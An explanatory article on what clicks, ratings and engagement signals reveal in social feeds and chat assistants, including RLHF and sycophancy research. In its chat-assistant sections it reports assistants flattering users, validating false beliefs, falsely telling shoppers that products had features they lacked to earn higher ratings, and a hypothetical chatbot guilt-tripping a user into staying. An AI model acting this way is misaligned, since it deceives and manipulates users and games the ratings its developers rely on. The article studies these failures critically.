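Platforms usually decide whether to launch a change after testing it for one or two weeks, but Cunningham and colleagues collected two cases in which a longer test produced the opposite result.

YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classified as "trashy" or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but it had recovered by three months and then rose above that of a comparison group. Facebook did the reverse, removing some of its quality measures, including its penalties for clickbait, from the feeds of a random group of users. These users were more active after a month but less active after two years.

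Workshop participants generally believed that many quality measures increase long-term retention, meaning that more people keep using the platform. Several platforms said that at least one of their survey-based predictions correlated with long-term retention, though Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence for this. If the participants are right, a company has a commercial reason to demote some of the content that gets the most clicks, though a weaker one for hate-reading that keeps people coming back for years.

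Asking people how they feel about a platform as a whole tends to be uninformative. Facebook's 2018 formula, which gave heavy weight to comments, raised the number of people reporting the highest satisfaction by 0.5%. A survey of 100,000 people found that the formula made no difference to their general well-being. A feed could therefore become considerably angrier without such surveys detecting it. Questions about single posts are more sensitive. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook used predicted "worth your time" answers to rank political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12%.

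Pinterest, which helped turn the workshop's findings into guidance for other companies, uses surveys to judge images. Zeng, a senior engineering manager there, and colleagues describe the work as part of a well-being pledge Pinterest signed in 2023. According to Note's summary, *Improving Quality of Recommended Content through Pinner Surveys*, the company asks users to rate images, trains a model on pairs of them to predict visual quality, and uses the predictions to promote better images and avoid clickbait. Each image's score is the same for every viewer, so it can demote ugly clickbait for everyone but can't show who wants to see an attractive photograph of a politician they despise.

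Pinterest's *A better internet is possible* also says that the company's ranking favours "explicit" signals such as saving an idea. Saving is more deliberate than clicking, but people save things for their own use, not to instruct the feed. For example, someone writing an article about a columnist's worst paragraphs would save a lot of them. Pinterest's account doesn't include a test of whether saves reflect what people endorse.

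### What "not interested" and "dislike" change

Buttons let people object to recommendations without waiting for a survey. The best-known test of them, now mainly of historical interest, is *Does This Button Work?* (Ricks and McCrosky, 2022), an audit of YouTube for the Mozilla Foundation with 22,722 volunteers. A browser extension put a "Stop Recommending" button on each recommended video. When a volunteer pressed it, the extension secretly either pressed one of YouTube's own buttons, chosen at random for that volunteer, or sent YouTube nothing. The researchers then counted "bad recommendations", meaning later recommended videos that were similar to one the volunteer had rejected.

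In *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023) tested the same buttons with simulated users in August 2022. Each simulated user watched 40 videos on a topic, such as right-wing politics or atheist criticism of religion, then tried 40 times to remove that topic from its recommendations. The two studies' results match for one button and differ sharply for another.

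| Button | Bad recommendations prevented (Mozilla) | Fall in homepage recommendations on the topic (Liu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% | 49% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% | 77% |
| Dislike | 12% | 45% on videos already watched, 30% on recommended ones |
| Not interested | 11% | 88% |

The difference probably comes from what else the users did. A simulated user pressed "not interested" up to 40 times on one topic and watched nothing in between. Mozilla's volunteers used YouTube normally, and Liu and colleagues suggest that some may have kept watching videos like the ones they rejected. The woman would do the same if she pressed the button in the morning and opened the columnist's next video at night. So "not interested" could work poorly for ambivalent hate-readers, even if it works well for people who stop watching what they reject.

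None of the buttons significantly changed the recommendations beside a video. A person who had cleared a topic from her homepage could still see it recommended beside the first video on that topic she opened.

The buttons also differ in what they remove. "Don't recommend channel" removed almost everything from the channels the simulated users had rejected, but 16–24% of homepage recommendations were still on the topic, from other channels. It would remove the columnist but leave his imitators. Someone who is monitoring him needs to keep him and remove the imitators, which neither button offers. YouTube responded to Mozilla, according to 9to5Google, that its controls deliberately don't filter out whole topics or viewpoints because doing so could create echo chambers. That is a reasonable worry about politics, but it means the button does less than many people would expect from its name.

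In a more recent study of TikTok's mobile app, *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) built accounts that watched videos about a topic, then copied each account's history to create several identical accounts that could behave differently. In one test, cooking videos made up 30.5% of the feed for accounts that kept watching them, 16% for accounts that skipped them and 4.75% for accounts that pressed "not interested". The last figure was statistically indistinguishable from the share shown to an account with no interest in cooking.

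The effect could wear off once an account changed its behaviour. Kaplan and colleagues had some accounts reject a topic over 200 videos and then start watching it again. They counted it as a relapse if the account got significantly more of the topic than a copy that kept rejecting it. Accounts that had rejected the topic by skipping relapsed in all five runs for cooking, four of five for fitness and two of five for sports betting. Relapses were less common among accounts that had pressed the button.

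A feed ought to respond when someone takes up cooking again, but the same responsiveness means that one evening of hate-reading could undo weeks of progress for someone trying to stop. Social Media Today quoted Meta as saying that "Show Less" on Reels lowers a video's ranking score only temporarily. A platform could instead ask people whether a rejection should last, which would distinguish someone who is tired of a topic this week from someone trying to break a habit.

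Pressing "not interested" doesn't always express disapproval either. In the interview study *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025), it was the most common form of explicit feedback, reported by 21 participants. One of them said that rejecting many similar recommendations could bring up more niche content and make a feed more diverse. Someone who uses the button this way might press it on posts she likes, which would break the assumption behind the "See less often" anchor.

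### Whether people use the controls

On most of the platforms in the workshop, no more than a few percent of users used any ranking control other than following accounts. This is partly because many users don't know the controls exist. Liu and colleagues surveyed 300 American adults who used YouTube and, after adjusting for age and gender, estimated that 44% did not know about the "not interested" option. Among those who knew about it and had been shown videos they didn't want, 83% had used it. On TikTok, people have to open the "Share" menu or hold a finger on the video to find "not interested". One platform at the workshop had increased participation as much as tenfold by making its controls easier to find or prompting people to use them.

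Even when a control is simple, the effort of changing a setting affects how many people use it. Cunningham and colleagues cite an internal Meta document about hiding the number of likes on posts. Only 0.72% of people turned the feature on themselves, but 35% left it on when it was the default. Usage is therefore poor evidence of whether people want a control, since they may just be leaving the default in place.

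The few people who use negative controls can still help others. In a 2022 analysis, Facebook found that people used negative reactions about 0.5% as often as positive ones. Even so, when it ranked posts using predictions of who would dismiss them, "worth your time" ratings rose by 3.3% and viral inflammatory content fell by 8–10%. Ranking this way gives a small group a lot of influence, and some people report or block posts strategically to hide them from others, so some platforms limit how much these actions can count.

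### Re-ranking by declared values

A person who sets her preferences in advance doesn't have to reject posts one at a time. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* tested a way to do this with Schwartz's 19 values, the same list that Epstein and colleagues used to study X. A language model, GPT-4o, rates how strongly each post expresses each value, from 0 to 6. The user gives each value a weight from −1 to 1, and the system sorts the posts by:

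**score(post) = Σᵥ weightᵥ × ratingᵥ, summing over the 19 values**

Suppose the woman gives caring a weight of 1, power −1 and tradition 0.5. A column that rates 5 for power and 4 for tradition scores −5 + 2 = −3. Her neighbour's post about a missing dog, which rates 4 for caring, scores 4. The method can therefore give different scores to two posts that draw the same number of replies.

However, the model gives a post that contradicts a value a rating of 0 for that value, the same as an unrelated post. If the woman raised only the slider for caring, a column mocking refugees would rank the same as a football result. To move the column down, she would have to find another value it expressed and lower that slider. The model also rates only a post's content, not who wrote it, so she couldn't use the sliders to keep seeing the columnist without also seeing his imitators.

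People and GPT-4o both rated 4,562 posts for the values they express. GPT-4o's ratings differed from the average human rating by 0.95 points, while a single human rater differed from the average of the others by 1.07. The model therefore rated posts about as well as one person, but people disagree a lot about which values a post expresses.

The researchers ran two experiments with American users' own feeds from X. In the first, 141 people filled in a questionnaire about their values. The researchers ranked posts by one of each person's top values and showed the result beside X's own ranking, without labels. Participants picked out the value-ranked feed 76.1% of the time, against 50% for guessing. They did well when the value was caring (89.7%) but no better than chance when it was avoiding upsetting others (47.1%).

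In the second experiment, 250 people set the weights themselves with sliders. Some could move only one slider, others up to five, and one group all 19. People who changed one value recognised their feed 72.6% of the time, and those who changed more than one did so 61.5% of the time. Some people with all 19 sliders complained that there were too many, while people with fewer complained that they had to leave out values they cared about.

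The experiments show that the sliders changed the feed roughly as people specified, which any such control must do to be useful. But people can recognise a feed without wanting it, so the experiments don't show that anyone would rather read the result. Each participant also used the system in only one session.

Kolluri, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Alexandria*, gave people a much longer list of values. They began with 145 from six frameworks, including general theories of human needs and studies of what Reddit communities care about. They dropped those that a model couldn't judge from a single post, such as diversity of content, which left 111, then merged values that tended to appear in the same posts, which left 78. A browser extension used a language model to rate about 70 posts at a time from the user's X feed and re-sorted them in five to ten seconds. On a sample of 12 values, the model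 agreed with human raters 81.2% of the time about whether a post expressed the value.

In interviews with 12 users, ten preferred the full library to a single framework. One user got a lot of political posts after her first attempt, worked out which of her values might be causing it and changed them. In an experiment with 257 people, 44 got the full library and the rest each got one of the six frameworks. Participants had ten minutes to adjust their feeds. Those with the full library changed the weights on about 38 values on average, roughly half the total. That suggests people can cope with a long list, but these participants were paid, and Kolluri and colleagues did not test whether anyone would adjust the weights unprompted.

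People may have been describing an ideal self when they chose these values. Three quarters of those with the full library adjusted "Wisdom" or "Usefulness", and people mostly turned these up. Few would tell a researcher that they wanted less wisdom. But people also turned up "Cheerful", which had a higher average weight than either, so not all of the answers were high-minded. To find out how far people were idealising, researchers would need to record whether people read the wise and useful posts they got. Even if people read fewer of them, that wouldn't prove they had been idealising, since people in Khambatta and colleagues' experiment were less likely to choose the articles that left them feeling better off.

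A user who sets her own values may also end up hearing only from people who share them. A liberal who set the slider for tradition low would lose many conservative posts, including thoughtful ones. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* proposes limiting how far anyone can suppress a value compared with other users, or adding posts that express opposing values but appeal widely. Either remedy would override part of what the user asked for. A feed ranked by engagement can be just as narrow, so it would also be hard to justify applying such limits only to people who use sliders.

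### Requests in plain language

Sliders don't let users set conditions. Someone might want posts about caring, but only when the subject is politics, and *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* suggests letting people say so in their own words. Some participants in the 2024 workshop also thought that an assistant built on a language model could give people more control than a fixed set of buttons. Neither proposal came with a test on real feeds.

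The woman who hate-reads a columnist could write, "Show me his column once a week, but nobody who writes like him." The platform would then learn that she is monitoring him, which it couldn't learn from her clicks, a survey about one post or any of the buttons.

Workshop participants thought that people who rarely press a button might be even less willing to write a sentence, and that the assistant would need to know enough about each post to follow the request. The assistant would also have to decide what to do when people's behaviour contradicted their words. If the woman asked for less of the columnist and then opened every column of his that still appeared, a system that kept learning from her clicks could gradually start showing her more of them again. She could prevent this by adding "even if I click on him", if the platform let her instruction override her clicks.

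## What ratings of a chat assistant measure

Companies train chat assistants partly on ratings, a form of explicit feedback that people give deliberately. Like angry clicks, these ratings can be ambiguous, because a person can honestly rate an answer highly and later regret acting on it.

### From a rating to a trained assistant

Ratings come from hired raters, who compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one, and from users, who press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. Developers can use either kind to train a reward model, a second model that scores any answer. The assistant then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Researchers call this procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

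Reward models that learn from comparisons usually rely on the Bradley-Terry formula, in which *r* is an answer's score:

**P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(A) − r(B)]))**

This is the Boltzmann model for a choice between two options, with β set to 1. If raters choose A over B 60% of the time, A's score has to be ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, higher than B's. As with clicks, the formula doesn't include people's reasons for choosing.

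Suppose the woman who reads the columnist drafts an angry reply to him and asks a chat assistant whether it is fair. The assistant calls the draft devastating and fully justified, when it could have pointed out that she misquoted him. She gives the answer a thumbs-up and posts the reply. The next day she wishes someone had stopped her, but the company's record contains only the flattering answer and the thumbs-up.

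When a user replies to a column she disapproves of, the feed treats her reply as approval. If she gives a chat assistant a high rating, the training process treats her approval in the moment as a judgment she would endorse on reflection. Both systems assume a fixed link between what she does and what she values, but their errors differ. The feed is wrong about how she felt while reading, whereas the reward model is right about how she felt but wrong about whether she would stand by it.

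When a platform can't tell what a click means, it can ask the user. Asking is less likely to help with a thumbs-up, because the rating is already an answer to a question and the user would probably give the same answer a minute later.

The resulting fault is usually called sycophancy, a chat assistant's tendency to agree with or flatter users even when doing so makes its answers less accurate or harms the users' interests.

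### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including whether an answer is correct, safe and popular with users. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT, along with changes to memory and more recent data. OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It says user feedback can favour agreeable answers and so probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

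OpenAI's standard evaluations of the model looked good before release, and a small number of users seemed to like it in an A/B test, which compares how people respond to two versions of a product. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process. It launched the update because of the users' reactions, and later called this the wrong decision.

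The A/B test measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, so it relied partly on the same kind of evidence as the new reward signal. If users tend to rate flattery highly, training on their ratings makes a model more flattering, and the model then scores better on a test that counts user ratings.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account from the same week, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and said the company would weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. In the later account, OpenAI also committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good.

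The episode shows that users can give good ratings to a model its maker considers harmful, in a product that 500 million people were using each week. It is weaker evidence about the thumbs signal in particular, because OpenAI changed several things at once, described its explanation as an early assessment and published no comparison with a model trained without the thumbs data. OpenAI also defended the thumbs-down, which usually means that something went wrong, so the problem seems to lie mainly with the thumbs-up.

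### Whether people rate flattery highly

Experiments can vary flattery while holding the rest of the assistant constant. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, ran three such experiments with 2,405 Americans in total. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at the centre of a dispute from a Reddit forum whose members vote on who is in the wrong. The forum had judged this person to be at fault, but participants didn't know that. They read either an answer that affirmed the person's actions or one that agreed with the forum. In the third experiment, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight turns.

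| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being in the right, after flattery | Willingness to repair the relationship, after flattery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with a warm or neutral style | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined dispute, with the answer credited to a person or an AI | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

Participants nevertheless rated the flattering answers 9–15% higher in quality, trusted the source more and were more willing to consult it again. The letters they wrote to the other person in the dispute were consistent with the participants' own answers. After an unflattering answer, 75% of the letters apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% after a flattering one.

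Raters told to mark down flattery may not recognise it. Participants often described the flattering chatbot as "objective" or "fair". Participants who believed an AI had written an answer rated it lower than those who believed a person had written the same text, but the answer influenced both groups' judgment equally.

The live chat offered a starker contrast than most real choices between answers. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) give its instructions in the preprint of the same title. One chatbot was told to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified, and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Some of the difference in ratings could reflect a dislike of being condemned. The study had no neutral condition, partly because people tended to read neutral answers as agreement. A tactful answer that raised the other person's point of view might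 have earned ratings as good as the flattering one.

No outsider had judged who was at fault in the real conflicts, so some participants may have been right to feel justified. The experiments show that people prefer answers that make them less willing to apologise. But because everyone gave their ratings straight after reading or chatting, the experiments don't show whether people would withdraw those ratings after a week of not speaking to a friend.

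Cheng and colleagues found that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than human advisers did. They tested models such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7 in 2025, so the figure may not hold for current assistants.

### How training enlarges a small bias

A modest preference among raters for answers that agree with the user can become a strong one in the assistant. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this happens. They consider prompts in which the user reveals a false belief, and divide the possible answers into those that agree with it and those that correct it.

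In the simplest case, all agreeing answers have one score and all correcting answers have another. Training then changes the odds of agreement as follows:

**odds after training = odds before training × exp(strength × score gap)**

The score gap is the score of the agreeing answers minus the score of the correcting answers. The strength is how hard training pushes the assistant towards high scores.

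Suppose an assistant agrees with a certain mistake 20% of the time before training, and raters prefer the agreeing answer in 60% of comparisons. The score gap is then 0.41, as in the earlier example.

| Strength of training | How often the assistant agrees with the mistake |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 1 | 27% |
| 5 | 65% |
| 10 | 94% |

At a strength of 10, the assistant agrees with the mistake far more often than the raters preferred agreement. If 60% of raters preferred the correction instead, training at a strength of 5 would reduce agreement from 20% to about 3%. The risk is also fairly low if the assistant rarely makes the mistake before training. If it agreed only 0.1% of the time, training at a strength of 5 with raters who favor agreement would raise this to less than 1%.

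Real answers vary in quality, so the score gap depends on more than how often each kind of answer wins. Shapira and colleagues show that, under light training, the result depends on the average log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer, taken across pairs that contain one agreeing and one correcting answer. Suppose raters prefer the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but the tenth pair contains a correction so good that they prefer it 99% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of all comparisons, but the average log-odds is 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or about −0.09. Training would therefore still favour correction, because the strong preference in the tenth pair outweighs the mild preferences in the other nine.

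Shapira and colleagues then examined public reward models. They took factual questions and added a user's mistaken guess, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure", or a challenge to a previous answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then compared the average scores. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for about 30–40% of the prompts.

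They also had an assistant write several answers to each prompt and kept the one that the reward model scored highest. As the number of answers grew, agreement rose on the prompts where the reward model favoured agreement and fell on the others, as the theory predicts. The reward models favoured the truth on most questions, but on the rest, stronger optimisation made the answers less truthful. These questions had factual answers, and reward models may behave differently on personal advice, which has no answer key.

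Users' own ratings may be worse than those of hired raters. People are likely to prefer answers that agree with their false beliefs, and a user is more likely than a hired rater to hold a false belief expressed in the user's own prompt. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture that training produces more sycophancy when the people who write the prompts also rate the answers, as users do when they click thumbs up or down in a chat product. The conjecture fits OpenAI's experience, but they have not tested it.

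They propose subtracting a penalty from the score of any answer that agrees with a false belief. In the example above, a penalty of 0.41 would keep agreement at 20% however strong the training was. They prove that the right penalty prevents an increase in sycophancy while changing the trained assistant as little as possible. To apply it, a developer would need to detect agreement reliably and know which beliefs were false. That is feasible for trivia but hard for the woman's question about whether her reply to the columnist was fair.

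### Whether raters have a preference to report

The Bradley-Terry formula assumes that raters' choices reflect fairly stable preferences. Wu (2026) tested this in *Aligning to Illusions* with a trick from psychology. In a standard rating task, fifty people read two AI answers, chose the better one and explained their choice on the next page. Four times per person, that page showed the answer they had rejected, labeled as the one they had chosen.

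The 50 participants failed to notice 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of them missed all four of their own. Psychologists call this choice blindness. One participant had preferred an answer that traced Lucifer's title of "morning star" to the planet Venus. After the swap, the same person praised the other answer, which stated that Lucifer is a planet, for being "specific and accurate".

The 91% is not an error rate for ratings, because nobody swaps the answers in ordinary rating work. The page also showed only one answer, without a label, so participants had to rely on memory. Some participants reported nothing wrong but gave explanations that matched their original choice. Still, the result suggests that many people have no firm preference between two unfamiliar answers, and that asking them to explain their ratings would not reveal which ratings they would stand by.

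Wu also measured how much unreliable ratings harm reward models by reversing some of the labels used to train them. With 10% of labels reversed, one model's accuracy at predicting which answer people had preferred fell by only 0.9 percentage points. The average gap between the scores models gave to preferred and rejected answers was more sensitive. It halved when about 16% of labels were reversed for a small model, and about 33% for a larger one.

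When half the labels were reversed, the ratings contained no information. Choosing the answer that the reward model scored highest out of 64 was then no better than choosing at random. But the reward model's scores kept rising as it had more answers to choose from, so a developer who watched only those scores would have thought the answers were improving.

Although Wu reversed these labels at random, the scores shifted systematically towards tracking answer length. Their correlation with length rose from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.39 with half of them reversed. In a further test, Wu chose which labels to reverse and found that unreliable ratings do the most harm when two answers have similar scores. Reversing the 30% of pairs with the narrowest score gaps nearly destroyed the signal, while reversing the 30% with the widest gaps left it largely intact.

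If raters shared a taste for flattery, they would give higher scores to answers that agreed with them, and checking the reward model's accuracy might not reveal this. Developers usually check a reward model against ratings left out of its training. If the same kind of people gave those ratings, a model that had learned their taste for flattery would still predict the ratings well.

Replacing human raters with language models doesn't clearly solve this. Wu had models choose between answers and then pressed them to change their choices. Among the 13 models with a clean test, the median model switched 91% of the time.

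### What people said after acting on the advice

Anthropic's records of conversations with its assistant, Claude, are a rare source of data on both users' ratings and what happened to those users. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to look for conversations with "disempowerment potential", meaning those that could lead someone to believe false things, hand over moral judgments to the assistant, or let it make personal decisions that don't reflect their own values.

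Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, which could distort a user's beliefs, made up 0.076% of 1.5 million conversations from one week of December 2025. In some of these, the assistant answered claims of persecution with words such as "CONFIRMED". In other conversations, it wrote whole romantic messages that users appeared to send unchanged.

Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms were more likely than average to have a thumbs-up.

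Among conversations with signs that harm had occurred, ratings differed by the type of harm. Those in which users seemed to have adopted false beliefs still received more thumbs-up than average, but those in which users had acted against their own values received far fewer. Some people who had sent the assistant's messages to partners or relatives came back and wrote "it wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition".

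The method partly explains the low ratings after regret. Sharma and colleagues identified these cases largely by expressions of regret in the conversation, and someone who has just complained about bad advice is unlikely to press thumbs-up. The method also misses people who regretted a message but never returned to the chat. Each rating covers a whole conversation, so the data can't show whether the same person would have preferred a more cautious answer. Sharma and colleagues add that some people may really want to defer to an assistant, in which case a high rating is not a mistake.

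The high ratings from people who had adopted false beliefs are more troubling, because reflection alone may not correct them. If an assistant convinces a man that his neighbours are spying on him, he may think about the conversation for a month and still endorse it. He would stop endorsing it only if he found out that the belief was false. Asking users to rate advice later therefore helps only if they have learned something in the meantime.

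A reward model doesn't have to reproduce these ratings. Sharma and colleagues used 360 artificial prompts that invited disempowering replies to test a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Picking the answers it scored highest made disempowering replies neither much more nor much less common. The model therefore favoured them less than users' ratings did.

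### Complaints, corrections and repeated requests

Users often tell a chat assistant that its last answer was wrong, which is the closest thing in a chat to an angry reply on a feed. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled the user's messages in 109 conversations from two public collections, WildChat and LMSYS-chat-1M. In the later turns of long conversations, more than half the messages contained feedback, and very little of it was praise. Users mostly rephrased their request, said that the answer was wrong, supplied a correction or asked for something missing.

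This disapproval is easier to interpret than an outrage click. The woman addresses her angry replies to the columnist rather than the feed, but when she tells an assistant that it has misquoted him, she is addressing the system that made the mistake. Unlike a click, her message also identifies the fault and implies what a better answer would contain.

Software still has to find the complaints. Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, which found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback. Only 61% of the messages it flagged contained feedback. Newer models would probably do better, though people also disagreed about some messages.

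Praise was also a poor signal. The prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, and Liu and colleagues found that people tended to praise the assistant for going along with inappropriate requests. In one of the two collections, many such prompts were attempts to get around the model's safety rules, and users gave praise as encouragement. A developer who rewarded every praised answer would reward some answers that broke those rules.

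Liu and colleagues therefore concentrated on complaints. They had a stronger model rewrite the faulty answers, either using the user's complaint or from scratch, and compared the results with a reward model. On the LMSYS conversations, the rewrite that used the complaint won only 19% of comparisons when the reward model wasn't given the complaint, and 48% when it was. Training on such rewrites helped on a test of short questions but not on one with longer and more complex tasks. Liu and colleagues concluded that user feedback is a noisy signal for training.

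Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that the fault lies in how researchers have judged the rewrites. They planted errors in good answers, such as deleting the condition from a database command so that it would erase every account instead of only the inactive ones. They then asked two models to improve the answers, with and without a simulated complaint, and repeated the test with 1,000 complaints from real conversations. For the cases where only the rewrite with feedback had fixed the problem, they checked whether another language model, acting as judge, preferred it.

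| Source of the complaint and model doing the rewriting | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback | Judge preferred the rewrite that fixed the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted error, larger model | 86% | 96% | 55% |
| Planted error, smaller model | 43% | 78% | 81% |
| Real complaint, larger model | 70% | 89% | 34% |
| Real complaint, smaller model | 26% | 53% | 54% |

Feedback helped in every row, but the judge often didn't prefer the improved answer. Don-Yehiya and colleagues suspected that models are worst at judging errors they can't correct alone. In a further test, the larger model picked the fixed answer 88% of the time when it could have fixed the error without feedback, and 72% of the time when it had needed the feedback.

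The results for planted errors are convincing because the researchers knew what was wrong with each answer. The results for real complaints are less convincing because the language model that decided whether each rewrite had fixed the problem agreed only weakly with human annotators (0.24, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, compared with 0.81 for planted errors).

Some of the disagreement between the two papers may come from complaints that are valid only for the person who made them. Don-Yehiya and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. A judge who saw only the original request would have no reason to prefer the vegan version. The researchers used a model to filter out such cases, and it classified only 48% of the real complaints as ones that should apply to everyone who asked the same question. Complaints can therefore be useful,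 but before training on them, a developer has to separate those about errors from those about personal requirements.

Users can also be wrong. "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" is phrased as a correction, but Shapira and colleagues used it as one of their challenges to test for sycophancy. An assistant that treated every such message as proof of a mistake would learn to abandon correct answers. People also complain only about faults they notice and mind. The woman had no complaint about the answer that called her draft devastating, so training on complaints would not have discouraged it.

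### Rating an answer after the outcome

A developer could instead ask for a rating only after the user has seen the results of the advice. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a faster version called reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. After the assistant gives advice, a language model plays the user and makes a decision. Another simulation predicts the outcome, and the simulated user rates the assistant only after learning it.

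An assistant can earn a high immediate rating by making a bad product sound good, because the rating depends on what the user expects. In the simulation, the outcome depends on the product's real features, not on how the assistant described them, so the assistant gains nothing by overselling the product.

Liang and colleagues tested the method mainly on an assistant for online shoppers. The assistant could see each product's features and the shopper could not. They measured the shopper's real benefit like this:

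- Buying nothing scored 0.
- Buying a product that lacked a feature the shopper needed scored −1.
- Buying a suitable product scored the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid.

A shopper who paid $500 when a suitable television cost $400 would score 0.8. As training on immediate ratings raised an assistant's ratings, the simulated shoppers' real benefit fell. In one example, a shopper needed 8K resolution, and the assistant claimed that two televisions had it when neither did. The assistant trained with hindsight correctly said that none of the options had it.

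Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people to shop with one assistant or the other. Participants rated the assistant once after deciding whether to buy and again after buyers had learned whether the product met their needs. Buyers could then keep the product or return it.

| Result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
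| Rating after the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |

The first row shows that people rated the two assistants almost equally before they knew the outcome, so a company running an ordinary comparison of immediate ratings would have had no reason to prefer the honest one. Honesty reduced immediate satisfaction very little, which suggests that an assistant doesn't have to deceive people to please them.

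The training used simulated raters and small models that were already dated in 2025, so it is unclear how well the method would work on a large assistant. Training on shopping alone improved results on tests of other subjects but had only a slight effect on sycophancy. The sycophancy score, where lower is better, was 0.685 before training, 0.700 after training on immediate ratings and 0.667 after training on hindsight ratings.

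Shopping is also an easy case for hindsight, because a television either has the resolution or doesn't. If the woman's assistant learned from simulated consequences of her reply to the columnist, the simulation would have to predict how he and his readers would respond, and it could easily be wrong. Waiting for the real outcome would help if he published a correction of her misquotation. But if only people who shared her opinion of him responded, she might rate the flattering answer even higher the next day.

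## What long conversations and return visits to a chatbot measure

Companies that run chatbots also record implicit signals, such as how many messages people send and whether they come back. Suppose the woman who reads the columnist sends an assistant twelve messages about him one evening and opens the app again the next morning. She may find the assistant useful because each answer improves the reply she is drafting. She may enjoy the conversation. The assistant may keep misquoting him, so she has to keep correcting it. She may be arguing with it about whether he deserves a reply. It may have told her it would be lonely without her, so she feels guilty about leaving. Or she may have become attached to it and want its company more than its help.

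She would probably endorse more conversations like the first two and fewer like the next three. In the case of attachment, she might endorse either more or fewer. The message count and the return visit are the same in all six cases.

An unsolved problem can even make a bad assistant look better than a good one. Suppose each answer solves the user's problem with probability *s*, and after a failed answer she gives up with probability *g*. She then writes again with probability (1 − s)(1 − g), and the average number of messages she sends is:

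**1 / (1 − (1 − s)(1 − g))**

The table compares three invented assistants.

| Assistant | *s* | *g* | Messages per conversation | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 80% | 10% | 1.2 | 98% |
| Poor, with patient users | 10% | 10% | 5.3 | 53% |
| Poor, with impatient users | 10% | 80% | 1.2 | 12% |

The poor assistant gets more than four times as many messages as the good one when users are patient. When users are impatient, it gets the same number, although it solves only an eighth as many problems. Return visits are also ambiguous, because people come back both to ask something new and to try again.

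### Training a chatbot to keep people talking

Chai Research, whose app offers chatbots that act as friends, mentors or fictional characters, trained on this kind of signal early on. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) assumed that people who find a chatbot captivating will talk for longer and return more often. In the simplest version of their method, a chatbot's message counted as engaging if the user wrote anything afterwards, even "leave me alone". They trained a small reward model to predict whether the user would reply, had the chatbot write four responses each time, and sent the user the one with the highest score.

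Chai's users could also press a button to get a different reply. Irvine and colleagues compared three reward models. The first predicted whether the user would write again, the second predicted whether the user would accept the reply without pressing the button, and the third predicted both. They tested each model on a separate group of new users for thirty days, and another group used the chatbot without a reward model.

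| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in users returning on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user writes again | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The model that predicted whether people would keep writing was much better at lengthening conversations, but the one that predicted whether they would accept the reply was about twice as good at bringing them back. Each return figure has a margin of error of about 4.5 points, so the difference is probably real. Conversation length was therefore a poor guide even to Chai's commercial goal of keeping its users.

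Conversation length also depends on factors other than what the chatbot writes. When Irvine and colleagues delayed each reply by one second, conversations became 3% shorter, and a two-second delay made them 6% shorter.

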